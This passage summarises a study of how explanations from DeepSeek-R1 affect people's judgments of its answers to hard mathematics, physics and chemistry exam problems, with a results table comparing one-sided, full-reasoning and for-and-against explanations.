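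Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied questions that readers could not check. They showed high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each condition had 25 participants. The table shows the main results. The share of wrong answers accepted is calculated from the published figures.

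| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct judgments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 | 53.8 |
| Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 58.3 |
| Full reasoning | 76 | 55 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65 | 52 | 56.2 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. This fits the finding that the explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers even more, so people's judgments became slightly more accurate. With about 200 judgments per condition, accuracy differences of five or six points could be due to chance.

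Showing arguments for and against an answer looks like the most promising approach here, since people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. It didn't work on CommonsenseQA, where showing both arguments narrowed the gap between gold answers and distractors from 1.94 to 1.46. An objection may show someone who can't solve a physics problem where the solution is weak, but an invented reason for doubt offers little to someone who already knows that a bedroom is a good place to listen to the radio in private.
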